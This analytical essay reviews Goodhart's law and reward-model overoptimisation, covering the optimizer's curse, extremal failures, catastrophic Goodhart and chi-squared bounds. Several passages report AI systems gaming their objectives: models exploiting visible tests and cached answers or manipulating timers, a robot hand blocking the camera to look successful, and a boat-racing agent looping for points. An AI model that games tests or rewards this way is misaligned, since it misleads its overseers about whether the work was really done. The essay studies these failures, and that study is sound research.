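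A change in how the target relates to the proxy is harder to foresee. Suppose the target equals the proxy up to a value of 3 and drops by 4 beyond it. Only about one ordinary case in 740 lies past that boundary, and no amount of data from below it would reveal the drop. The candidate scoring highest on the proxy lies past the boundary about one time in eight when there are 100 candidates, and almost always when there are 10,000.

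Both varieties can affect a single proxy. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post by Garrabrant that Manheim and Garrabrant built on, uses height as a proxy for skill at basketball. In the regressional case, height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who was only 6 feet 3 inches tall. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play at all. His case is a change of regime because his height came from a different process than most tall people's.

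Garrabrant also describes a failure that needs only a limit on what is possible, without a bend or a new process. If two normal quantities are correlated and every combination outside a circle around the average is ruled out, selecting on one (the proxy) at first raises the other (the target) as well. Once the selected points reach the edge, raising the proxy further means moving along the circle and lowering the target. With a radius of 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the two rise together until the proxy is near 3 and the target near 2.7. At a proxy of 3.9 the target can be at most 0.9, and at a proxy of 4 it can only be 0. Random draws would take an astronomically long time to reach such extremes, but a method that builds candidates step by step might not.

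In all these models, weak selection gives good results. A developer who tried 10 candidates and then 100 in the bent example would see the target improve and would have good reason to try 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in the theory of agents, find this feature of extremal Goodhart frightening, because a proxy may show no sign of failing until optimisation becomes strong. They relate the two varieties to the difference between interpolation, which estimates values among known cases, and extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them.

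### The optimiser's curse

Statisticians and decision analysts call the disappointment in the interview example the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value is overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes, the expected disappointment is about twice the standard deviation.

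Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain and combining it with a prior, a statement of how good such options usually are, before choosing. This pulls high estimates down. In the interview example, it amounts to multiplying every score by one half.

Halving every score, though, doesn't change the order of the candidates. A reader raised this objection after Steiner wrote that a planner who picks the action with the highest predicted rating will "predictably mess up". The reader argued that if every prediction has the same noise, the planner should still pick that action, and the curse only means that it will turn out less good than predicted. Steiner conceded the point. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same argument in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says the curse lies in the over-optimistic forecast, not in the decision.

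The forecast can matter a great deal, and over-optimistic forecasts are common in familiar settings. Companies often test changes to a product on randomly chosen users and launch the changes that do best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) say in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the estimated effects of the launched changes are often too high. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two evaluated their policies by a method prone to this bias. Both problems can arise under ordinary conditions. If an over-optimistic forecast counts as a proxy failure, most proxy failures may well happen in familiar settings, which would count against the strong form of the claim.

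The objection about equal noise holds only if a higher score always raises the corrected estimate. It does with normal noise, but Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which it doesn't. The target is normal with a variance of 1, and the proxy is the target plus or minus 10, with equal probability. An option that scores 11.2 is almost certainly worth 1.2, since a value of 21.2 is extremely unlikely. An option that scores −8 is worth about 2. Both options have the same kind of noise, but the correction reverses their order. Selecting the highest score can also fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare.

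Usually, though, the correction changes the choice because some estimates are noisier than others. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins plus an error, equal to the difference between two dice rolls. It also shows how many sides the dice had. One box is labelled 50 with one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice, and the highest label among them is 60. Each of those nine holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than if they had picked the box labelled 50.

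Arbital gives an example with larger stakes. Five actions are truly worth $10 each, and a planner estimates their values with a standard error of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, with a standard error of $100. A planner who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, typically believing it is worth around $100. The average loss is about $17, compared with $5 for choosing at random. So noise can also make selection harmful even when the relation between estimated and true value is linear, provided some estimates are noisier than others and nobody corrects for this.

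### Why distance from the data matters

Steiner replied to his critic that uneven noise comes "for free" when someone fits a curve to data. Many curves pass close to a given set of points but diverge far from them, so an accurate error estimate has to widen with distance from the data.

If the analyst with 30 noisy cases fits a curve that allows for a bend, the curve's predictions are much less certain far from the average case. The standard error is about 0.2 for an average case and about 2 for a case four standard deviations out.

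Suppose now that options are usually worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a planner has to choose between two of them. One lies near the data, where the model predicts a value of 2 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other lies far away, where the model predicts 5 with an error of 3. The shrinkage factors are

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 3^2} = 0.1$$

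The corrected values are 1.6 for the near option and 0.5 for the far one. The planner should prefer the far option only if the model predicts a value above 16 for it. A planner who ignores the correction takes the far option. The more options the planner searches, the more badly estimated ones like this will appear near the top of the list.

In both regressional and extremal Goodhart, the planner picks an option whose high estimate is partly due to error. When the error is equally large everywhere, correcting for it shrinks every estimate by the same factor, so the planner still picks the right option. When the error grows with distance from familiar cases, selection favours distant options because their errors are larger. Steiner remarks that both varieties simplify the same underlying mathematics, and that the regressional one simplifies it further by assuming a noise term with convenient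 properties. Gao and colleagues suggest interpreting separate coefficients of their fitted curves as the regressional and extremal parts.

Steiner applies the idea to preferences with an example about food. Ten models of a diner's tastes all fit what the diner has eaten so far. Nine of them rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The median rating is 2, but the average is about 102, so a planner who ranks meals by their average would serve this one ahead of any dish that all ten models rate as excellent. A search through everything edible would find such a meal if it existed, but a search through ordinary dinners seldom would, because the models must give roughly similar ratings to food the diner already eats.

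Here the data are the diner's own choices, so anything far from the data is also far from the context where the diner's preferences formed. The meal therefore illustrates the claim better than the interview or the overlong answer, although the same arithmetic applies to a thermometer or a reward model.

### What the correction takes for granted

The comparison between the near and far options used the same prior for both. But unusual options may vary more in true value than ordinary ones, which can change the answer. If the far option's prior has a standard deviation of 3, its shrinkage factor becomes 9/(9 + 9), or one half, and its corrected value is 2.5. The planner should then choose it over the near option. So greater uncertainty about distant options does not by itself make them bad choices. The argument for staying near the data also needs the assumption that strange options are seldom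 much better than familiar ones, and inventors and explorers have sometimes done well by acting against that assumption.

If the relation in the bent example had curved upwards, to x + 0.2x², the distant options would have been better than the straight line predicted. An analyst who thought upward and downward bends equally likely would have no reason to expect disappointment on average. Any reason to expect a downward bend has to come from knowledge of the target, such as the fact that readers tire of long answers.

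A correction can also rely on the wrong model. Suppose the analyst with 30 cases is sure the relation is a straight line. At a distance of 4, the line predicts 3.8, with a stated standard error of only about 0.75. With a standard normal prior, the corrected value is about 2.4, but the true value is 0.8. The correction removes less than half of the error because the analyst did not allow for the possibility that the relation is not a straight line.

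Arbital's entry argues that strong search makes this worse, because a search over enough possibilities is likely to find any large flaw in the prior or the error estimates. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same doubt about proposals optimised to look good to a particular prior, and they would not trust human judgement under those conditions either.

The two varieties share the same mathematics but differ in how easily the error can be detected. Every interview candidate has their own luck, so the employer can check the winner with a second interview. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one proxy, then using another with independent errors to find out how good the choice is. In the bent example, every distant option suffers from the same mistaken extrapolation, and a second proxy calibrated on the same ordinary cases could easily repeat it. To detect the mistake, someone would need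 to measure the target itself for distant options.

### Shifts that optimisation causes

One of Garrabrant's examples of extremal Goodhart started a dispute about what the term should cover. People evolved a taste for sugar in an environment where sugar was scarce and correlated with nutrition and survival. They later learned to produce large amounts of it, ate too much and became less healthy.

A reader of the post thought sugar was the wrong kind of example, because our ancestors wanted calories and would have benefited from snack cakes. Sugar became a problem because its benefit turns negative at high intakes, and nobody had data from that range. The reader reserved the term "Goodhart failure" for cases where either the signal or the value stays in its usual range while the two diverge, as when artificial sweeteners separate sweetness from calories. He did not want the term to cover every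 extrapolation beyond the data.

Garrabrant replied that he was treating sugar as a proxy for what is good for a person. He agreed that a mismatch between the data and present conditions is often not a Goodhart failure. In his view, it becomes one when someone's optimisation makes the proxy large and this makes conditions differ from those in the data, because the optimisation has then caused the failure.

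Garrabrant's rule suits the claim about preference contexts because that claim is about where optimisation leads. The rule also excludes failures in unfamiliar conditions that selection did not create. For example, a recession puts a lender in unfamiliar conditions, and a credit score may then stop predicting who repays a loan, but choosing borrowers by their scores did not cause the recession. To tell whether the recession or selection caused the failure, the lender could look at borrowers it had accepted at random during the same recession. If the score predicts badly for them too, selection did not cause the failure, but if it predicts well for them and badly only among the highest scorers, selection probably did.

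KL divergence misses changes in what users ask, which limits it as a measure of distance from familiar cases. If users start asking a language model about topics absent from the reward model's training data, the reward model may score the answers inaccurately even though the policy is still at 0 nats because nobody has optimised it. Finding that proxies fail in such conditions would support the weak form of the claim, but it would not be evidence that optimisation leads people into those conditions.

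## What does the claim predict that rival explanations do not?

An output can be unfamiliar to a reward model, because it is unlike the model's training data, or unfamiliar to people, because it lies outside the contexts where their preferences formed. These two kinds of unfamiliarity need separate tests, because a reward model can fail on an output that any person could easily judge. Discussions of Goodhart's law often don't distinguish them, since hard optimisation can lead to both.

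Unfamiliarity to a reward model is the easier of the two to define. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes a "reward-model generalization gap", the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of outputs that people labelled and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs. The book likens this gap to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking them to the right answers stays the same. The comparison assumes that right answers still exist for the new inputs. Under the claim about preference contexts, this assumption fails for outcomes far enough from ordinary life, where people may have no settled preference for the reward model to predict.

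Crossing the two kinds of unfamiliarity gives four kinds of case:

| | People have a clear preference | People's preferences give out |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the reward model** | A needless apology in an answer to a simple question | Another answer about whether to have your brain destroyed and copied into a computer, when labellers have already compared thousands |
| **Strange to the reward model** | An image optimised until a classifier sees "maximum dog" | A plan for a new kind of society, found by searching for the highest score |

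The apology example comes from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Apologies are ordinary text, and someone who asked for a train time knows they didn't want an apology. A policy trained against such a model might eventually apologise far more than any response in the training data, which would move the case down a row.

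"Maximum dog" is Steiner's name for the image someone gets by repeatedly altering a picture to make a classifier more confident that it shows a dog. People would not call the result a dog. Steiner expects adversarial examples like this to be unambiguously bad, because the model has missed the reasons behind people's labels and people can use those reasons to explain what is wrong. He suspects that two similar people could disagree about the brain copy, another of his examples, or that one person could reach a different view of it after reading the same books in another order.

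Some cases that people can't judge still belong in the left-hand column. Steiner says he might be unable to evaluate a chess plan proposed by Garry Kasparov, even though he has a perfectly good preference for winning. He lacks knowledge that he would gain by seeing how the game ended. But someone unsure about having their brain copied might know exactly what would happen and still not know whether they wanted it.

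Only cases in the right-hand column test what is distinctive about the claim, no matter how many cases like maximum dog turn up. Steiner thinks an AI system is unlikely to recommend something truly ambiguous by chance, but more likely to do so after developers have patched the learning process to stop it from choosing adversarial examples or manipulating people. If he is right, crude failures would hide the ambiguous ones for as long as proxies were crude, and the scarcity of right-hand cases today would be only weak evidence against the claim.

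### Five predictions

If a proxy fails because optimisation leaves the region where people checked it, then checking it over a wider region should allow more optimisation before the true score peaks. A fair test would widen the range of the training data but keep the number of comparisons fixed, since more data would help on almost any account. In the earlier example of the bent relation, the estimate of the bend from 30 ordinary cases had a standard error of about 0.13. Spreading 30 cases over a range twice as wide would cut that to about 0.03. Matching that precision within the original range would take about 480 cases.

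Among outputs with the same proxy score, those furthest from the training data should also fall furthest short. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind in reward hacking, where a policy earns a high proxy score without doing what its developers wanted. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were consistently outliers in the reward model's internal representation, while normal responses from optimised policies stayed close to those of the reference policy. This helps to distinguish the rows of the table but not the columns, because the representation belongs to a reward model and contains no record of what people have experienced.

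The third prediction is that fresh labels from the new region will repair the proxy. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curves to work out what happens when a developer repeatedly stops optimising, collects new comparisons and trains a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds raises the final true score by an amount proportional to log k, so going from two rounds to four helps as much as going from one to two. The gain comes entirely from the extremal part of the curve, and the regressional part does not change.

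Fresh labels should repair a proxy only where people have preferences to report. Labellers with no settled view about brain copying will still pick one of two answers if a form requires it. Another group, or the same group after reading the arguments in a different order, may pick the other. The new reward model will learn whichever labels it received, and may predict them accurately. A successful repair is therefore evidence that a failure belonged in the left-hand column, as long as other people would give the same labels.

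The claim also predicts that reversals, meaning outright falls in the true score, will be rare in familiar situations. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a reversal on unfamiliar questions during training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On difficult health questions unlike those used in training, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72 per cent. A similar run on science questions lost 22 points from its peak. The test questions were the same throughout, so their unfamiliarity alone can't explain the fall, which came with further optimisation.

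Those results fit the prediction, since the damage in the paper was greatest on unfamiliar questions. They also belong in the left-hand column, because a doctor can usually tell a good answer to a health question from a bad one. A direct test would count reversals among all the proxies that people optimise in familiar situations, including working proxies that nobody writes about.

Finally, people's judgements should become less consistent as outcomes grow stranger. Labellers should disagree with one another more often, and each labeller should change their answer more often when someone rewords the question. Of the five predictions, only this one is directly about people's preferences. The other four could be true even if people knew exactly what they wanted in every possible world.

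When testing this prediction, it is also easy to mistake a near-tie between answers for a lack of settled preferences. In the usual reward-model formula, agreement between labellers depends on how far apart two answers are in quality. Two independent labellers will agree about 79 per cent of the time if the gap is two points, but only about 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, if it is half a point. Optimisation that makes every answer about equally good will therefore reduce agreement even if people's preferences are settled. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could slightly improve one of the options in a way that everyone values. If the options were nearly tied, most people should now choose the improved one. If people had no settled preference between them, many would keep their original choice.

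### What would point to another explanation

The simplest rival explanation is that human feedback is noisy even on familiar questions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. But well-behaved noise, as in the interview example, makes the true score rise too little and never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues found that the true score did fall, and they conclude that either the noise was of another kind or something besides noise was involved. Another check would be to collect more labels for the old comparisons. This should reduce a failure caused by noise but do little for one caused by distance from familiar questions, because the old comparisons contain so little information about the new region.

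Proxies may also fail because they omit something people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this called the proxy compression hypothesis, in which training reduces many considerations to one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may then receive the same score, and optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. The fabricated argument need not look unusual, so a researcher could look for such failures by searching ordinary outputs for pairs that the proxy scores alike but where people clearly prefer one. Adding the missing feature should then repair the proxy without any data from new regions, which the claim does not predict.

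However, both explanations can be true at once. Wang and colleagues themselves say that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy breaks down. Leaving a feature out of the proxy may do no harm until optimisation breaks its correlation with the features the proxy includes. Length and flattery, the features usually blamed, can both mislead a reward model in situations that people know well.

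Heavy-tailed error is harder to recognise because it can produce a reversal without any change in the underlying relation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a thick enough tail compared with the target, the proxy and the target become negatively related among the highest proxy scores. In that case, the size of an error should be unrelated to distance from the training data. The most overrated outputs could look ordinary apart from their score, and a large enough unoptimised random sample should contain a few like them.

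Another explanation is that the proxy predicts people's judgements correctly but the judgements are mistaken. In one experiment, a robot hand learning to grasp a ball from people's ratings learned to put itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed. A second camera would fix this problem by showing the evaluators what they had missed. If evaluators agree once they have that information, they had a clear preference all along and were wrong about the facts. The claim is favoured if their answers still depend on the wording of the question when they know all the relevant facts. This comparison matters most for the right-hand column, because both explanations predict that human approval will become a worse guide.

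A capable agent may also exploit a proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, collects cases from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which models exploited visible tests and cached answers or manipulated the timer. Test files are ordinary in programming, so a proxy can fail without either kind of unfamiliarity.

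*EvalSafetyGap* also cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models. The difference doesn't favour deliberate exploitation over the claim, because both explanations predict more failures after more optimisation. A more useful experiment would keep the optimisation the same and vary whether the agent can read the scoring code. The survey also recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. An agent that looks for exploits should then try to find another.

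Distance would still matter even if there were clear evidence that an agent intended to exploit a reward model. The agent would have good reason to look for weak points where the reward model's training data were thin, so distance might predict where it attacks even if its goals explain why.

### Measuring distance before the failure

All these tests depend on what counts as far from familiar, which can easily be decided after seeing what went wrong. OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding its score. The system learned to drive the boat in circles, collecting the same three power-ups while crashing and on fire, and never finished the race. By contrast, training on the score in the Atari game Breakout produces skilful and eventually superhuman play.

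Superhuman Breakout is outside the range of human play, so a defender of the claim can't explain the boat's failure just by saying that it had left the range of human play in which score and skill went together. Steiner explains the success in Breakout by saying that the game is small enough to contain no perverse solution. This is reasonable, though the evidence for it is largely that training didn't find one. Any disaster is new in some respect if there were none in training, so a failure can always be called unfamiliar afterwards. Distance predicts nothing if we judge how familiar a case was by whether it succeeded.

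Researchers must fix their measure of a case's distance from the contexts where preferences formed before they know the true scores, calculate it without using the proxy's errors, and apply it to successes as well as failures. A distant case that turns out well must then count against the claim. The measure must also predict failures better than optimisation pressure alone, because pressure and distance usually rise together and most of the rival explanations also predict more failures as pressure increases.

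*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one candidate method, training several reward models and using them together to estimate uncertainty. If their scores for an output differ widely, the models are probably extrapolating. Calculating this disagreement doesn't require the true score. But models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that an output resembles their training data.

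*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* identifies another possible signal in the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The paper compares these states for eight overoptimised and eight normal responses and finds them useful for telling the two groups apart. This is promising, but the researchers had already sorted the responses, so it does not yet show that hidden states can predict failure in advance. To show that, a threshold chosen on those sixteen responses would have to identify failures in responses that nobody had graded. According to *generalization and caution agenda*, a research plan on how AI systems should act when uncertain, there is much less work on detecting unfamiliar inputs for systems that act in the world than for image classifiers.

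*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that without a mathematical description of the gap between an objective and what developers intend, nobody can tell a harmless gap from one that will make the objective fail under strong optimisation. If that is right, no measure of distance will show exactly where a given proxy fails. But a measure could still support the weak form of the claim by ranking a hundred proxies by risk, even if it was wrong about many of them individually.

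All these candidates measure distance from data or from a model's usual outputs. Distance from the contexts where people formed their preferences needs a separate measure that doesn't rely on disagreement. Researchers could ask one group of people how often they have faced similar choices and what followed, then have a different group make the choice. The first group would have to rate familiarity without seeing the second group's answers. Developers would also have to avoid training a policy to earn high familiarity ratings, since the ratings would then be another proxy under optimisation.

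## Does theory make distance from familiar cases the deciding quantity?

Theorems about proxies state when optimisation helps or harms the target. If distance from familiar cases decides the outcome, it should be one of their conditions. It is in some known theorems, as distance from a reference policy, but in others a proxy can fail without it. All of these theorems assume that the target has a definite value in every possible state, so they can test proxies but not people's preferences. The experiments with gold reward models have the same limit.

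### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of utility, its word for the target, and an error. A developer trains a policy to raise the proxy, with a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The tail is light if the probability of an error above t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e⁻ᵗ, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

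If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's expected utility grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. If error is instead heavy-tailed and utility is still light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no more useful than that policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

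An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An optimised policy gives 1 per cent of its probability to a group of outputs that had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the reference policy, and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-10}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.184 - 0.010 \approx 0.17 \text{ nats}$$

This is slightly less than the 0.19 nats for choosing the better of two drafts. If the reward model overrates these outputs by 1,000 points and they are no better than average, the mean proxy reward rises by 10 points and the target doesn't rise.

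Now suppose there are also outputs that the reward model overrates by a million points, with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Moving one hundred-thousandth of the probability to them also raises the mean reward by 10, and adds only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. If the tail continues like this, the larger the errors, the less divergence the same gain requires. With an exponential tail, an error above 1,000 would have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a gain of 10 would require about 10 nats whether it came from errors of a thousand or of a million. The exponential is therefore the boundary between light and heavy tails.

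The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A developer sampling from the reference policy would need about ten billion outputs to see one of the overrated ones. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together under a fixed penalty, which may let utility grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a set value.

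Tails matter even when KL divergence isn't used. Kwa and colleagues also consider selection by a threshold, as in the example of the regulator. They make slightly stronger assumptions about the tails and assume that error is independent of utility. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected outputs then returns to that of an unselected sample if the error is heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if it is light-tailed.

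In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a milder, intermediate case, in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it, with an exponential tail. If the error averages 0.1, about a tenth of options have a measured score above 1. Those options have an average goal of 0.9, and raising the cutoff further doesn't change that average. This is a "weak" Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation neither helps nor harms the goal.

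For thicker tails, they suggest that selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting about the top half, but no fewer, and selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The earlier interview example had a correlation of 0.71, which would justify no selection under this rule. Yet interviewing more people always helped there, because luck had a normal distribution. So the same correlation can justify very different amounts of selection, depending on how thick the tails are.

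### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret and included one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

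Random samples reveal little about very rare outputs, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found was very improbable under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This suggests that the reward has a light tail, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences and did not measure the error directly.

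Later evidence is mixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models still often look roughly light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were built for. They then trained a policy to find token sequences that a newer reward model scores too highly, a method that can produce high-scoring gibberish. When this training included a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. However, such a tail can still count as light in the theorem. The theorem also concerns the reference policy's outputs, but these came from the trained policy.

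If reward models have light-tailed errors, Gao and colleagues' results need another explanation, because the true score should not have fallen if those errors were also independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility were not independent. A policy optimised for high error may produce features that the reward model scores too highly and people dislike. They also accept that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, although the open ones did not.

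Error that depends on the target can do damage even if it averages zero at every level of the target. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normal with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Almost all of the highest proxy scores then belong to middling outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average target of the selected outputs approaches 0 as the threshold rises. With these numbers it approaches 1, but in either case it stays bounded, which it would not if the error were independent and light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance everywhere but the heaviest tail where the target is lowest. Selecting for high proxy scores then lowers the average target without limit.

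None of these models includes distance from familiar cases. In the example with the ceiling, the misleading outputs come from the middle two thirds of the quality range. Experiments would have to establish whether the errors of real reward models grow with distance from the training data.

### Two measures of distance from a policy

KL divergence barely registers the shift to the overrated outputs because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. For those outputs the ratio is 100 million, but its logarithm is only about 18, and they make up only 1 per cent of what the policy produces. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

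$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders:

| Change to the policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 49 |
| 1% moved to outputs that had probability 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.17 | 1,000,000 |

Best-of-n can't make the third change with such a small KL divergence, because it never multiplies an output's probability by more than n. Giving those outputs a 1 per cent chance of being in the pool would take about 100 million draws, and the KL divergence would then be about 17 nats.

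In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use chi-squared divergence to determine when a proxy remains safe to optimise. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before optimisation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. These definitions exclude rewards that were never related to the true reward, and results that are merely disappointing, such as when the top-scoring candidate turns out less able than the interview suggested.

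The definition comes close to the claim about familiar cases, because it requires the proxy to work only in the situations the base policy usually encounters. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the true reward was short commuting times and the proxy was average speed, and the two correlated under ordinary driving. But self-driving cars optimised for average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so the base policy had provided almost no evidence about that behaviour.

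Their theorem limits how much harm such a change can do. Let r be the correlation between proxy and target under the base policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations there. Then

$$\text{gain in target} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To see why, we can write the proxy as r times the target plus a remainder uncorrelated with the target. Under the base policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1 − r²) · √χ² must therefore come from the target.

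The bound is exact in the example with the overrated outputs. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and the proxy has no other errors. Errors of 1,000 points with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ add only 0.0001 to the proxy's variance, so its correlation with the target is 0.99995. The remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.01 and √χ² is 1,000, so the policy could have gained 10 points from error alone. The proxy rose by 10, so the bound guarantees a gain of zero, which is what the target gained. A developer relying on the near-perfect correlation and the small KL divergence would not have expected this failure.

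In ordinary cases the bound is much more pessimistic. With a correlation of 0.9 and a normally distributed proxy, best-of-10 guarantees a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in the target. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at about best-of-57, and at best-of-100 the bound allows a loss of 0.6. In the interview example, the bound allows hiring the best of 100 people to lower ability by as much as 3.5 standard deviations, but doing so actually raises it by 1.8. The theorem therefore gives a reason to trust a proxy close to the base policy, but no reason to expect failure far from it. If an optimised policy does anything that the base policy never does, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

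It also matters whether policies are compared by their actions or by the situations those actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy's actions were close to the base policy's, since it was only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each step, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The theorem uses the divergence between the two policies in the situations and actions that occur over the whole run. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure based on actions alone can give a similar guarantee. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly for an AI system that takes many steps.

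Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes the logarithm of one plus chi-squared. A fixed limit on such a divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The result doesn't show that the target will improve.

These theorems give some support to the weak form of the claim, because the harm they allow grows with distance from the base policy. However, commuters stuck on an on-ramp have been in traffic jams before and know they dislike them.

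### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something and resources are limited. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this in 2020, and the philosopher Neth restates and criticises their model in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, a state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible value. More of any feature is better but uses more of a fixed supply of resources. The proxy counts only some of the features.

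When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, lowering it would free resources that could raise a feature the proxy counts. The argument doesn't rely on noise or estimation error, so it applies even when the proxy is perfectly accurate about the features it includes.

Minimising the omitted features is not always harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It means, roughly, that nobody can keep trading one feature for another indefinitely without exceeding the budget or falling below any given level of utility. They prove that under this condition, optimising the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

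Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In his main example, utility is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), where neither can fall below zero and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64, while maximising happiness alone leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Maximising happiness therefore lowers utility by 1.75 for someone who starts with 3 of each, but raises it by 0.25 for someone who starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation does harm. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value, although a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

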